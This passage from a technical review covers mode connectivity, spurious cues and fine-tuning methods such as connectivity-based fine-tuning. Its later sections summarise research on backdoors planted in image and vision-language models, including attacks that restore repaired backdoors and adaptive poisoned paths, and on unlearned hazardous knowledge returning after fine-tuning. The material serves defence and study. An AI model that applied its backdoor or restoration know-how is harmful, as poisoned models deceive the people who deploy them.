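where f_A and f_B are the outputs of the original networks. Averaging the weights then has almost the same effect as averaging the predictions, apart from the scale. This requires two conditions. The relu neurons must respond almost linearly along the path, which is a general form of the condition that no neuron changes sign. The weights of each network must also barely respond to the other's features, a condition called reciprocal orthogonality. Both depend on the trained weight matrices having low rank, meaning that they respond to only a few directions of their input. When Ito and colleagues weakened weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, the rank increased and the averaged networks no longer performed well.

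If the same happened with a shape classifier and a background classifier, their average would act like a vote between them. Both classify ordinary photographs correctly, so the average would too, and there would be no accuracy barrier despite their different mechanisms. Ito and colleagues tested only pairs trained on the same data, so it is unknown whether very wide networks with different mechanisms can be averaged this way.

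## Does ordinary fine-tuning change the mechanism?

Suppose a classifier relies on the background of photographs to predict their labels. The simplest repair is naive fine-tuning, which means training it further on photographs whose backgrounds give no clue to the label, with no term in the loss that targets its mechanism. Lubana and colleagues tried this on networks trained with a planted cue, and many of the networks kept using the cue. Those networks also had no loss barrier between them and the originals. This suggests that the loss landscape is involved, but a simpler explanation is that training on images without the cue never penalizes a network for using it.

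### Training cue networks on clean images

Lubana and colleagues took VGG-13 and ResNet-18 networks trained on images with cues and trained them for another 100 passes on the original images, without cues. They repeated this with several initial learning rates. In each run, the learning rate, which controls how far each training step moves the weights, fell to a tenth of its value after 40 passes and again after 80. They then aligned the neurons and plotted accuracy along the straight line from each original network to its fine-tuned version.

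At small and medium learning rates, there was no loss barrier between the original and fine-tuned networks on images with the cue. The two networks also responded similarly when the cue was missing or in a random place, so fine-tuning had not removed the reliance on the cue. At a large learning rate, a barrier appeared and the fine-tuned network was invariant to the cue. A barrier also appeared, even at small rates, if every image in the original training had contained the cue. The results on CIFAR-100 and Dominoes were similar.

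A related experiment with less clean data shows how much the learning rate matters. Here the group fine-tuned ResNet-18 networks on only 2,500 clean CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the accuracies afterwards, averaged over three seeds:

| Original images with a box | Initial learning rate | Without cue | Randomized cue | Randomized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.01 | 75.7% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
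| 60% | 0.001 | 75.8% | 17.5% | 90.1% |
| 90% | 0.01 | 67.2% | 49.6% | 46.6% |
| 90% | 0.001 | 64.7% | 15.3% | 90.7% |

A high number in the last column means the network follows the box. At the smaller rate, both networks follow it almost completely. At the larger rate, the network that had seen more boxes lost much more of its reliance on them. A plausible reason is that it had learned less about the objects, so its loss on clean images started higher and fine-tuning changed it more.

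In the extreme case, every image the network was first trained on has a box. The network then learns nothing about objects and can only guess on clean images. Lubana and colleagues point out that it has no mechanism to carry over to the new data and must learn a new one. Learning to recognize objects guarantees a difference in mechanism, because the network is no longer invariant to replacing the photograph. However, it may still use the box. Learning a second mechanism and dropping the first both count as a change under the definition, but only dropping the first would repair the classifier.

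A large learning rate removes the reliance on the cue but can also reduce accuracy. Large steps can carry the weights far from where they started and destroy useful features along with the unwanted ones, so the network has to relearn much of the task from the clean data. 50,000 clean images are enough for this, but 2,500 are not. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on those 2,500 images was about 28 points less accurate than the fine-tuned networks in the first two rows. Lubana and colleagues left the large-rate results out of this comparison because accuracy on clean images was often poor.

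### Why might the cue survive?

Consider a hidden neuron that is active only when a box is present. Its output is a = relu(w·x), and it adds va to the score of some class. If δ is the derivative of the loss with respect to that score, the gradients are

∂L/∂v = δa, and ∂L/∂w = δvx if the neuron is active, or 0 if it is not.

On a clean image the neuron is inactive, so a = 0 and both gradients are zero. Clean images will therefore not change v or w, however long we train on them. If someone later puts a box in the wrong place, the neuron will still push the network toward the wrong class. In real networks, cue detectors are spread over many neurons that also respond to other things, so training on clean images will change some of those neurons, but it won't specifically discourage the network from using the box.

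Weight decay could explain part of the effect of the learning rate. At each step it shrinks every weight in proportion to the learning rate, even when the data give no gradient. Suppose fine-tuning on all 50,000 images used the same settings as the original training, with batches of 256, momentum of 0.9 and weight decay of 10⁻⁴. Over 100 passes, a weight with no gradient from the data would shrink by about 58% if the rate started at 0.1, by 8% if it started at 0.01, and by less than 1% if it started at 0.001. A large rate could therefore weaken an unused cue detector whether or not there is a barrier. These figures are rough, because normalization layers can offset some of the shrinkage.

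The lack of a barrier at smaller rates is also unsurprising. Yao and colleagues note that networks that share an early part of their training are often linearly connected. A fine-tuned network shares all of the original's training. If fine-tuning barely moves the weights, there will probably be no barrier between the two networks and they will probably use the same mechanism, but neither would cause the other.

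*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* speculates that averaging networks does little harm when they share top singular vectors, the directions in which a weight matrix acts most strongly, and that averaging removes these directions when the networks don't share them. In the thesis's experiment, random disturbances during training, applied long before these directions had settled, produced barriers between the final networks, and the networks' top singular vectors stopped matching at the same time. Fine-tuning with a small learning rate may leave the directions in place, though the experiment didn't test which input attributes the networks used.

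The practical argument also depends on a claim that the theory doesn't support. Lubana and colleagues note that naive fine-tuning often produces a network linearly connected to the original, and infer that it may keep the original's mechanism. This inference assumes the workshop claim that connected networks are similar, which can fail, for example, when one retrains only the last layer.

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* also says that fine-tuning has to get over a loss barrier to learn a mechanism of very different complexity. But the barrier is on the straight line between the two networks' weights, and training doesn't have to follow that line. In the paper's own experiments, curved low-loss paths connected networks that use the cue to networks that don't. Whether fine-tuning follows such a path depends on the gradient, and clean data may provide no gradient in that direction.

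Fine-tuning at a small learning rate on images with the box in a random place could separate the two explanations, because relying on the box would then raise the loss. If the network stopped relying on the box and remained connected to the original, missing gradients would be the better explanation for the earlier failure. If it stopped relying on the box only when a barrier appeared, the case for the geometric explanation would be much stronger. Lubana and colleagues don't report this test.

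The nearest evidence comes from their work on connectivity-based fine-tuning, which adds a barrier term to the loss. In one variant they removed that term and kept another, which pulls each class's average features on images with the cue toward its average features on clean images. This variant therefore trains on images with the cue but doesn't deliberately create a barrier. For networks whose original data contained 60% cue images, the accuracies with a randomized cue were:

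| Dataset | Naive fine-tuning, medium rate | With the feature term, no barrier term |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with box | 23.6% | 69.3% |
| Dominoes | 43.8% | 63.2% |
| CIFAR-100 with box | 12.8% | 17.5% |

On CIFAR-10 and Dominoes, a gradient from images with the cue removed much of the network's reliance on the cue. On CIFAR-100 it made little difference, so missing gradients may not be the whole explanation. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93% when the box agreed with the label and 75.8% when there was no box, so the network still made some use of the box. The paper doesn't report whether barriers appeared in these runs.

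### Old capabilities under a wrapper

In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) studied what fine-tuning changes inside a network, using tasks simple enough to trace. Four of them had also worked on the mode connectivity paper, so this isn't evidence from an independent team.

Jain and colleagues trained small transformers to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one setting, 99.9% of these counting examples asked for the letter a and 0.1% for the letter b. They then fine-tuned the transformer to count b on strings in which b always occurred one more time than a, so it could get the right answer by counting a and adding one. They call the added step a wrapper, meaning a small, localized change on top of an old capability.

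Three tests supported this account. After fine-tuning at a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the transformer's ability to count a and made it worse at counting b. A linear classifier could still read the number of a's from the internal activations. When retrained to count a, the transformer reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps, whereas one that had originally learned to count b needed 4,500 steps and a larger learning rate.

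Jain and colleagues also built transformers by hand from a known program that counts *a*, so they could see whether fine-tuning altered the computation. The attention stayed on *a* unless the learning rate was large enough and the counts of *a* and *b* were no longer linked. Without that link, counting *a* was useless for the new task, so using the old computation increased the loss. This fits the missing-gradient explanation, but a gradient isn't always sufficient, since at a small learning rate the attention stayed on *a* even without the link.

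The group repeated the test with small language models that write children's stories. They fine-tuned the models to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. They compared these models with a control whose pretraining data had no stories with twists. Two of the fine-tuned models offer the fairest comparison because they and the control all began with twists in 12% of their stories. After 30 steps, 56% and 44% of the two models' stories had twists, compared with 31% of the control's. After 300 steps, the figures were 69% and 81%, compared with 44%. The fine-tuned models had apparently kept some of what they needed to write twists.

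Whether a wrapper counts as a new mechanism depends on the definition. A wrapper can change which input attributes affect the output, and therefore the network's invariances, while leaving most of the underlying circuit the same. A behavioral test would then indicate a different mechanism, even though an internal test would show the old one with a small addition.

### Language models after pretraining

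Much of the recent literature takes a similar view of larger models. According to *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), the dominant hypothesis is that fine-tuning on example answers mainly draws out capabilities the model already has. The matter isn't settled, though. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) proposes a formal way to distinguish drawing out a capability from teaching a new one, and calls for more precise experiments.

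The most detailed recent evidence comes from *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026), which studies a kind of spurious cue. A language model that answers a multiple-choice question correctly will often switch to a wrong answer if the user adds "I think the answer is B." The paper traces this behavior to a small set of attention heads. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting the outputs of eight heads to their values without the cue reversed 69% to 92% of the switched answers. Resetting random sets of eight heads reversed at most 8%.

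These heads seem to predate fine-tuning. Most of the pretrained models already followed cues in plain text. A head's query and output weights help determine where it attends and what it passes on, and replacing these heads' fine-tuned weights with the pretrained ones barely changed the fine-tuned model's behavior. But fine-tuning affected when the model used the heads. Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B on about 200 ordinary assistant examples that contained no cues. In chat format, the resulting model followed cues at least as often as a version fine-tuned on 939,000 examples. So training on clean data can make a model's reliance on a cue worse by extending it to a new setting.

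Later training also changed the internal computation. Gupta and colleagues compared models before and after a final stage of reinforcement learning that rewards answers a program can check. Cues had a stronger effect after this stage in 12 of 13 tests. In two models with 7–8 billion weights, they also ran each version with the other version's attention patterns in six middle layers. For cues that suggest an answer, this swap moved the cue's effect 61% to 73% of the way to the other version's level.

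The control experiments mostly support this result. In one model, the test failed a standard the researchers had set in advance, because the first random sets of layers had effects that were too large. The sets with large effects included a layer that holds an important cue-following head. New sets that avoided such layers all moved the effect by less than 30%. The swap shows where the change acts but not which weights caused it, because attention patterns also depend on the output of earlier layers. The heads also played only a modest role when the models wrote free-form answers, and the study did not measure loss barriers.

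In *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) found little correlation between how much a layer's activations and attention changed during fine-tuning and whether the layer contained the components that drive performance on the task. Measures of how much a network has changed overall, including its distance from the original weights, could therefore miss small but important changes or pick up large, unimportant ones.

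### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more predictable?

If fine-tuning mostly reuses what the model learned in pretraining, the state of the pretrained model may determine whether different runs end with the same mechanism. Robert Kirk, who co-led the wrapper study, developed this idea in an informal post. He calls training path-dependent if irrelevant details such as the random seed change the outcome. He suggests that fine-tuning becomes less path-dependent as pretraining approaches convergence, where further training brings little improvement.

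Kirk contrasts BERT with RoBERTa, which had much more pretraining. Averaging the weights of several fine-tuned RoBERTa models works well, which suggests that they lie in one basin, unlike the BERT models. He proposes that a pretrained model has many features that could solve the new task, and that different runs use different sets of them unless enough pretraining has made one set stand out as the most predictive. Large language models at the time usually saw their training data only once, so he expected them to resemble BERT, with different seeds leading to different mechanisms.

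Kirk calls this speculation, says he wrote it in about two hours, and notes that experiments could test it. His argument has two weak steps. He infers shared mechanisms from linear connectivity, an inference with known counterexamples. He also assumes that RoBERTa models are linearly connected, but Juneja and colleagues found that these models lacked clusters, not that they lacked barriers. RoBERTa also has a different pretraining objective, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of pretraining length.

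In the closest later test, by Kwok and colleagues, more pretraining didn't reliably lower the barriers between fine-tuned copies, contrary to the prediction. The test didn't compare the copies' heuristics, so the part of Kirk's claim about mechanisms remains open.

*Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) found that accuracy on some language tasks varied considerably across five fine-tuning seeds. On COPA, a test of causal reasoning, the standard deviation was about 3.6 percentage points (a variance of 12.83). But models can differ in accuracy while using the same mechanism.

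Two studies varied the pretraining seed. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, found that larger models' predictions diverged, then grew more alike again late in training, while smaller models' predictions never did. Van der Wal, Lesci and Müller-Eberstein (2025), in *PolyPythias*, found that training was largely consistent across seeds for models of 14 to 410 million weights, with a few outliers. Both results make it plausible that long training brings models closer together, but neither shows that copies fine-tuned from one model will come to use the same features.

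A direct test of Kirk's claim would fine-tune checkpoints from several stages of one pretraining run, with many seeds per checkpoint, then measure the loss barriers between the resulting models and compare their performance on diagnostic sets. A limited search found no such test on a large language model, and cost is one likely reason. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which compares three seeds in a study of cognitive biases, notes that fine-tuning large models is expensive and that comparisons across several seeds are rare.

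## Can a network be moved to a chosen mechanism?

If networks separated by a loss barrier tend to use different mechanisms, creating a barrier might change a network's mechanism. Lubana and colleagues propose a method based on this idea, connectivity-based fine-tuning (CBFT). On small images with a planted cue, it removed most of the network's reliance on the cue in cases where ordinary fine-tuning failed. However, CBFT also trains on labeled images with the cue, which the competing methods did not use, and its barrier term partly penalizes use of the cue directly. It is therefore unclear how much the barrier itself contributes.

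### The three terms of the loss

CBFT needs the original network's weights θ_C, its training set D_C, and a small set D_NC of clean images without the cue. It starts at θ_C and adjusts a copy θ to minimize

L_CE(D_NC; θ) + L_B + L_I/K,

where K is the number of classes. The first term is the cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, on the clean images. Naive fine-tuning would use this term alone.

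The second term creates the barrier:

L_B = mean over t of |1 − L_CE(D_C; (1−t)θ + tθ_C)|.

The term is smallest when every network on the line from θ to θ_C has a loss of 1 on the original training data. A cross-entropy of 1 corresponds to giving the correct label a probability of about 37%. The original network's loss on this data is close to zero, so at first the term pushes the loss up. Without a target loss, the term could grow without limit, because cross-entropy has no maximum.

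A barrier alone doesn't determine which new mechanism the network adopts, so the third term favors one that ignores the cue:

L_I = Σₖ ‖mₖ(D_C) − mₖ(D_NC)‖².

Here mₖ(D) is the average output of the layer before the classifier, taken over all images of class k in D. The term brings the two averages together. Because it compares averages, it doesn't require the same photograph with and without the box. In the experiments, D_C had 47,500 images and D_NC had 2,500 different ones.

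At each barrier step, CBFT draws a single t from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, truncated to the range 0 to 1. Lubana and colleagues chose this distribution to place the barrier near the middle of the line, but it is so wide that only 56% of draws fall in the middle half, compared with 50% for a uniform distribution.

Only θ can change, since θ_C stays fixed. If γ is the interpolated network, the chain rule gives

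∇_θ L = (1−t) ∇_γ L.

At t = 0.9, for example, moving θ moves the interpolated network only a tenth as far, so θ receives a tenth of the gradient. The program has to compute this gradient at γ and apply it to θ, so it alternates between separate barrier and invariance updates. Training takes 20 passes, with an initial learning rate of 0.01.

### Comparison with other ways of fine-tuning

Lubana and colleagues compared CBFT with naive fine-tuning, last-layer retraining, and linear probing followed by fine-tuning. Last-layer retraining replaces the network's final linear layer with a random one and trains only that layer on the clean images. Linear probing followed by fine-tuning does the same and then trains the whole network for another 20 passes. Training the last layer first is meant to protect the earlier features from the large gradients that a random last layer would cause.

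These are the accuracies of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 when 60% of the original images had a box:

| Method | Without cue | With cue | Randomized cue | Randomized image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive fine-tuning, medium rate | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% | 83.4% |
| Last-layer retraining | 71.6% | 95.1% | 36.3% | 57.1% |
| Linear probing, then fine-tuning | 70.6% | 88.1% | 21.0% | 70.7% |
| CBFT | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% | 8.75% |

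CBFT is 1.6 points less accurate than naive fine-tuning on clean images, but its accuracy is about the same whether the box indicates the correct label, is random or is absent. When the box is the only clue to the label, CBFT's accuracy is no better than chance.

In last-layer retraining, the new layer starts from random weights and is trained on images without boxes, so it can't learn to link a box position to a class from those images. Yet when a box appears on an unrelated photograph, the network predicts the class that the box indicates 57.1% of the time. The original network's frozen features must therefore respond to a class's box in much the same way as to its objects, so a new last layer can't easily separate the two. Retraining might work better on images with boxes in random places, because the layer could then learn to avoid the features that the boxes affect most.

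CBFT did less well on CIFAR-100. With boxes on 90% of the original images, its accuracy was 28.5% without the cue, 23.2% with a randomized cue and 46.0% with a randomized image, so the network still relied on the box for nearly half of the images. Naive fine-tuning at the medium rate was worse on all three tests, at 25.2%, 9.8% and 57.9%. On Dominoes, CBFT removed most of the reliance on the clothing picture, but accuracy on clean images fell more, from 77.4% to 72.0% when 60% of the original images had the cue.

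### What happens without each term

Lubana and colleagues also removed the barrier and invariance terms one at a time. Naive fine-tuning uses neither, so adding it gives all four combinations, again for 60% cue data:

| Dataset | Extra terms | Without cue | With cue | Randomized cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Neither | 75.7% | 98.4% | 23.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Invariance | 75.8% | 93% | 69.3% |
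| CIFAR-10 | Barrier | 73.4% | 69.4% | 68.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Both | 74.1% | 71.5% | 73.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | Neither | 44.4% | 99.2% | 12.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Invariance | 44.7% | 99.8% | 17.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Barrier | 43.2% | 59.4% | 36.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | Both | 42.7% | 65.0% | 36.4% |
| Dominoes | Neither | 77.4% | 96.8% | 43.8% |
| Dominoes | Invariance | 77.1% | 94.9% | 63.2% |
| Dominoes | Barrier | 74.2% | 40.4% | 41.8% |
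| Dominoes | Both | 72.0% | 64.9% | 67.5% |

Without the barrier term, the network still uses the cue somewhat, even on CIFAR-10 and Dominoes. This is probably because the invariance term compares only averages. A cue could leave a class's average features unchanged but still move unusual images of the class closer to that average, making them easier to classify.

Without the invariance term, the barrier term can lead to a different bad mechanism. Lubana and colleagues explain the low accuracy on Dominoes by saying that the network can become anti-correlated with the cue, or use it in reverse. The numbers don't fit this explanation well. A network that had learned to avoid the class indicated by the clothing would do much worse with matching clothing than with random clothing, which usually indicates a wrong class. But accuracy was 40.4% with matching clothing and 41.8% with random clothing.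 When 90% of the original images had the cue, the accuracies were 21.2% and 20.9%, compared with 66% with no clothing. The network seems to fail whenever any clothing is attached. This would also satisfy the barrier term, which only requires a higher loss on the original data.

### Is it the barrier or the extra data?

The three baselines trained only on the 2,500 clean images, while CBFT also used the 47,500 original images with their labels. These extra images could explain part of CBFT's advantage, and the effect of the invariance term on CIFAR-10 suggests that they do. On CIFAR-100, however, that term barely helps and the barrier term accounts for all of the improvement, so training on cue images is not enough by itself to produce it.

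The barrier term also raises the new network's own loss on the original data. At the start of fine-tuning, θ equals θ_C, so every point on the line between them is the original network. The term then reduces to |1 − L_CE(D_C; θ)|, and its gradient pushes this loss up. Later draws of t near 0 have a similar effect. With the factor 1−t included, the quarter of the line nearest the new network receives about 38% of the total weight.

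This resembles a method for machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular training data from a model. *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity* (Cheng and Amiri, 2026) describes the method, GradDiff, which minimizes the loss on the data to keep minus the loss on the data to forget. If t were always 0, the first two terms of CBFT would do nearly the same, keeping the clean images and forgetting the original ones, with a limit on how far the loss can rise. Comparing CBFT with this version would show whether the rest of the line matters, but Lubana and colleagues don't report that comparison.

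Their results suggest that the direct penalty has a strong effect. In all 12 settings, from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, CBFT's accuracy on images with the cue was between 64.9% and 72.9%, even though its accuracy without the cue ranged from 28.5% to 74.1%. This would be expected if the term held the loss on cue images near 1 at the new network itself. On CIFAR-10, a classifier that ignores the box gets about 74% right and may well have a loss close to 1. On CIFAR-100, such a classifier gets at most about 45% right, and its loss is probably well above 1. The barrier term would then push the loss down, which rewards the network for using the box. A higher target might therefore improve the CIFAR-100 results. Lubana and colleagues used a target of 1 throughout and did not tune it.

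However, the draws near t = 0 are probably necessary. Reordering or rescaling neurons could also create a barrier in the middle of the line while leaving the network's function unchanged. CBFT rules this out because a network with the same function would still have a low loss at t = 0. The draws near t = 0 therefore ensure that behavior changes, since they act directly on the new network.

Evidence from backdoors suggests that suitable data can be enough to move a network, without a barrier term. A backdoor resembles a planted cue, since an attacker adds a trigger to some training images and gives them a label they choose. Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, tested whether repaired image classifiers stay repaired. They trained each one for five passes on 1,000 images, a few of which had the trigger and the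 attacker's label. The backdoor returned in networks repaired by existing methods, with attack success rates of about 82% and 85% for two of the best methods.

The backdoor did not return after plain fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with 5% of the original training images poisoned, the average attack success rate was 1.3% after this repair and 2.2% after the attempt to restore the backdoor. On the straight line between the repaired and backdoored networks, attack success stayed low until more than 80% of the weights came from the backdoored network. For other repaired networks, it rose above 20% on the half of the line nearest the backdoored network. Here, fine-tuning on the right images moved the network away from its old behavior, which CBFT tries to do by creating a barrier.

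A defender rarely knows the trigger, so Min and colleagues also developed a method that uses approximate triggers reconstructed from the network. Path-Aware Minimization takes a step from the repaired network W toward the backdoored network W₀, computes the gradient there, and applies it to W:

W̃ = W + ρ(W₀ − W)/‖W₀ − W‖.

CBFT also computes gradients between two networks, but it raises the loss there on the original labels, while Path-Aware Minimization lowers the loss on clean and triggered images with correct labels. After Path-Aware Minimization, the attempt to restore the backdoor led to an average attack success of only 4.6%. An earlier method that used the same kind of reconstructed triggers didn't resist this attempt. This suggests that gradients from the path help when the data are imperfect, although the earlier method may differ from Path-Aware Minimization in other ways.

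CBFT uses images from D_C, where the box always agrees with the label, so ordinary training on them would make the network rely more on the box. If one can move the boxes, the obvious alternative to CBFT is to fine-tune on images with randomly placed boxes. CBFT would be more useful when one has images with the cue but can't edit them, as is often the case with natural backgrounds.

### Taking a repaired network from a path

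Another approach uses a low-loss path to find a better network instead of trying to create a barrier. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) trained a quadratic path between two backdoored networks on a small number of clean images, then used a network along that path as the repaired version.

The table compares this with fine-tuning on the same images. SVHN is a dataset of photographed house numbers.

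| Network and dataset | Clean images | Clean accuracy, path | Clean accuracy, fine-tuning | Attack success, path | Attack success, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 88% | 84% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 50 | 63% | 46% | 2.5% | 2.8% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 250 | 77% | 83% | 2.3% | 20% |
| ResNet, SVHN | 250 | 89% | 89% | 4.3% | 63% |

The path's benefit varies. For VGG on CIFAR-10, both methods remove the backdoor, and the path preserves more accuracy. For ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 250 images, the path removes more of the backdoor but is less accurate on clean images. In some cases, fine-tuning on clean images alone removes a planted rule surprisingly well.

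The repaired networks usually came from near one end of the path, at t = 0.1 or 0.2, though in one setting t was 0.7. At t = 0.1 on a quadratic path, the network's weights are a weighted average of the first backdoored network (81%), the trained middle point (18%) and the second backdoored network (1%). Most networks between t = 0.1 and 0.9 resisted the attack, but a user who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success. Clean accuracy tends to be lowest near the middle, so choosing t by clean accuracy alone would favor the ends, where the backdoor still works.

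Random changes to the weights did not have the same effect. When Zhao and colleagues added noise to the first VGG network, scaled to the difference between the two networks, clean accuracy fell to 21% while attack success stayed at 97%. A plausible explanation for why the path worked is that its middle point was trained only to fit clean images, and nothing in that training preserves the response to the trigger.

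This result is compatible with the idea behind CBFT. The path has low loss on clean images, but the attack works at both ends and mostly fails in between, so the loss on triggered images with the attacker's labels has a barrier along the path. The repaired network lies on that barrier, whereas CBFT puts the new network at one end of the line.

The defense also worked against an attacker who anticipated it. The attacker trained a whole path on poisoned images, so that every network on it had the backdoor, and then released only the two ends. After the defender trained a new path on clean images, most networks between t = 0.25 and 0.75 could still be repaired. When Zhao and colleagues had only one backdoored network, they fine-tuned it on 2,000 clean images and trained a path between the original and fine-tuned networks. With 250 images for the path, the attack failed completely at t = 0.25.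 But the trigger no longer affected the fine-tuned network either, and that network was more accurate on clean images, so the path offered little advantage in this case.

A path helps only if it is trained on data that favor the desired behavior. Zhao and colleagues also connected ordinary classifiers to classifiers trained to withstand adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes designed to cause errors. The paths had no loss barrier on ordinary images but had one on adversarial examples. *Bridging Models to Defend* (2023) therefore generates adversarial examples while training the path, so that training favors networks that withstand them.

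### Language models and real data

A limited search found no later test of CBFT on natural images or language models. Related methods that combine or connect weights have been used on language models, though. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023), a review, describes fine-mixing, which combines a backdoored model's weights with clean ones and then fine-tunes the mixture on clean data. This requires a clean model with the same architecture, such as the pretrained model the backdoored one came from.

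*Exploring Nonlinear Pathway in Parameter Space for Machine Unlearning* (2025) applies the path idea to unlearning. It trains a curved path and searches along it for the best unlearned network, changing only weights that matter for the data to be forgotten and are less important for the remaining data.

Cheng and Amiri instead average networks along such a path. They unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from a language model twice, trained a curve between the two resulting models, and averaged the weights of those models and three networks along the curve. Accuracy on questions about the knowledge to forget fell from 24.1% to 21.5%. This is little evidence of further forgetting, because the questions have four possible answers and the first figure was already at chance. More usefully, the unlearning held up better in the averaged model when they fine-tuned it on ordinary Wikipedia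 text, which can bring unlearned knowledge back.

Choosing a network on a path requires measuring the right behavior. Cheng and Amiri found a curve along which performance on both the retained and the forgotten news text barely changed, while a measure of privacy leakage varied between −100 and +100. Along straight lines from original to unlearned models, the networks first stopped reproducing the text word for word and only later lost the knowledge in it, so someone who tested only for copied text could choose a network that still has that knowledge.

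Recent methods for removing backdoors and spurious cues often look for directions in the weights rather than use a loss barrier. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests this approach on models that describe images or answer questions about them. Fine-tuning on clean data left attack success above 83% for five of six attacks on one model. On another, it nearly eliminated one attack, but the model's score on clean questions fell from 83.56 to 8.66. The proposed method fine-tunes a reference copy for eight steps on 64 clean examples, then uses it to identify directions to remove from the backdoored model's weights. The paper reports that this reliably removed the backdoor in both models.

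For spurious cues, *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes fine-tuning a model twice. The first run learns the cue along with the task. The method then estimates a direction uvᵀ in each weight matrix that corresponds to the cue, returns to the pretrained model, and fine-tunes it again with that direction removed from every gradient g:

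g − ⟨g, uvᵀ⟩uvᵀ.

This method needs no labels for the cue and no separate clean set. It assumes that the cue mainly affects one direction while the task affects many, so removing one direction reduces task performance only slightly. The mixed features in the CIFAR-10 networks suggest that this assumption won't always hold.

Waterbirds would be a good dataset for a fair test of CBFT on natural-looking images, because other methods, such as the one in *Let Samples Speak*, have already reduced models' reliance on the background in it. Researchers could give every method the same images and compare full CBFT with versions that fix t at 0 or omit the barrier term.

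## Can connectivity show that two networks compute the same way?

Measuring a loss barrier takes much less work than comparing two networks' mechanisms, but it can't replace that comparison. Measuring a barrier takes two networks, one dataset and a few dozen evaluations, while comparing mechanisms requires knowing which attributes to change or tracing the circuits inside each network. A barrier is a reason to look for a difference in mechanism, although it has other common causes. The absence of a barrier is only weak evidence that two networks work the same way.

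The strength of the evidence from finding a barrier, or finding none, depends on how often barriers occur in pairs with the same mechanism and in pairs with different mechanisms. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of same-mechanism pairs have a barrier after alignment, and 40% of different-mechanism pairs do. If we find a barrier, the odds that the mechanisms differ rise by a factor of 0.4/0.1 = 4. If we find none, the odds that they are the same rise by a factor of only 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. The real rates are unknown and probably vary with width, architecture and training method, so anyone who uses the test has to estimate them from pairs whose mechanisms are already known.

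### Barriers caused by averaging

Suppose alignment pairs a neuron in one network with a neuron in the other, and their responses have the same variance σ² and correlation ρ. If the averaged neuron's response is the average of the two, its variance is (1+ρ)σ²/2. With ρ = 0.4, the variance falls to 70% of the original. If every layer lost the same share and nothing restored it, about 3% of the variance would remain after ten layers, and the last layers would receive much weaker signals than they received in training.

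*REPAIR* (2022) calls this variance collapse and finds it in ResNet-18 and VGG-11 networks averaged after alignment. Rescaling the hidden neurons so that their statistics match those of the original networks significantly lowered the barriers across many architectures, datasets and widths. *The Non-Local Model Merging Problem* (2024) describes how to rescale them by adding batch normalization, which standardizes activations, wherever the variance has collapsed.

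A barrier that disappears after rescaling may still reflect a difference in mechanism. The correlation ρ is low when paired neurons respond to different things, as expected if one network detects hulls and the other detects water. Rescaling can therefore hide a difference in mechanism as well as correct a side effect of averaging. The rescaled network is also no longer a weighted average of the originals, so its low loss doesn't mean they are linearly connected in the usual sense. Reporting the barrier both with and without rescaling is safest.

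### Barriers caused by a missed symmetry

Lubana and colleagues state their conjecture in two ways. The main text applies it to networks that cannot be linearly connected "up to architectural symmetries", while the appendix says "up to permutations of neurons", which is easier to test. The two versions are equivalent only if no other symmetry affects whether networks can be linearly connected.

They argue that reordering neurons is the only symmetry that matters for networks found by SGD. Training is as likely to start from a reordered copy of the initial weights as from the original, and the reordered copy leads to the reordered solution, but training rarely reaches unevenly rescaled weights.

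For transformers, however, the same argument implies that permutations are not enough. An attention head decides how strongly one position x attends to another position x′ by computing the score

(xW_Q)(x′W_K)ᵀ,

where W_Q and W_K are the head's query and key weights. For any invertible matrix U, replacing W_Q with W_QUᵀ and W_K with W_KU⁻¹ leaves every score unchanged, because U cancels. In the simplest case, a head has one query weight and one key weight. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) give the same scores, but their average is (0, 0), so the averaged head attends equally to every position. Reordering the heads doesn't help.

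If U is a rotation and the initial weights come from a normal distribution, the rotated starting point is as likely as the original, and SGD takes it to the rotated solution. Transformers usually train with optimizers that adjust each weight separately, so the correspondence is only approximate for them. Even so, nothing makes two independent runs end with their heads in the same orientation.

*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi et al., 2025) sorts such symmetries into four classes, from permutations up to arbitrary invertible matrices. The table shows where the main ones occur. The residual stream is the vector that every layer reads from and adds to.

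| Part of the transformer | Change that preserves the function |
|---|---|
| Neurons between attention layers | Reorder them |
| Attention heads | Reorder them, or split one into weighted parts |
| Query and key weights of a head | Multiply by an invertible matrix and its inverse |
| Value and output weights of a head | Multiply by an invertible matrix and its inverse |
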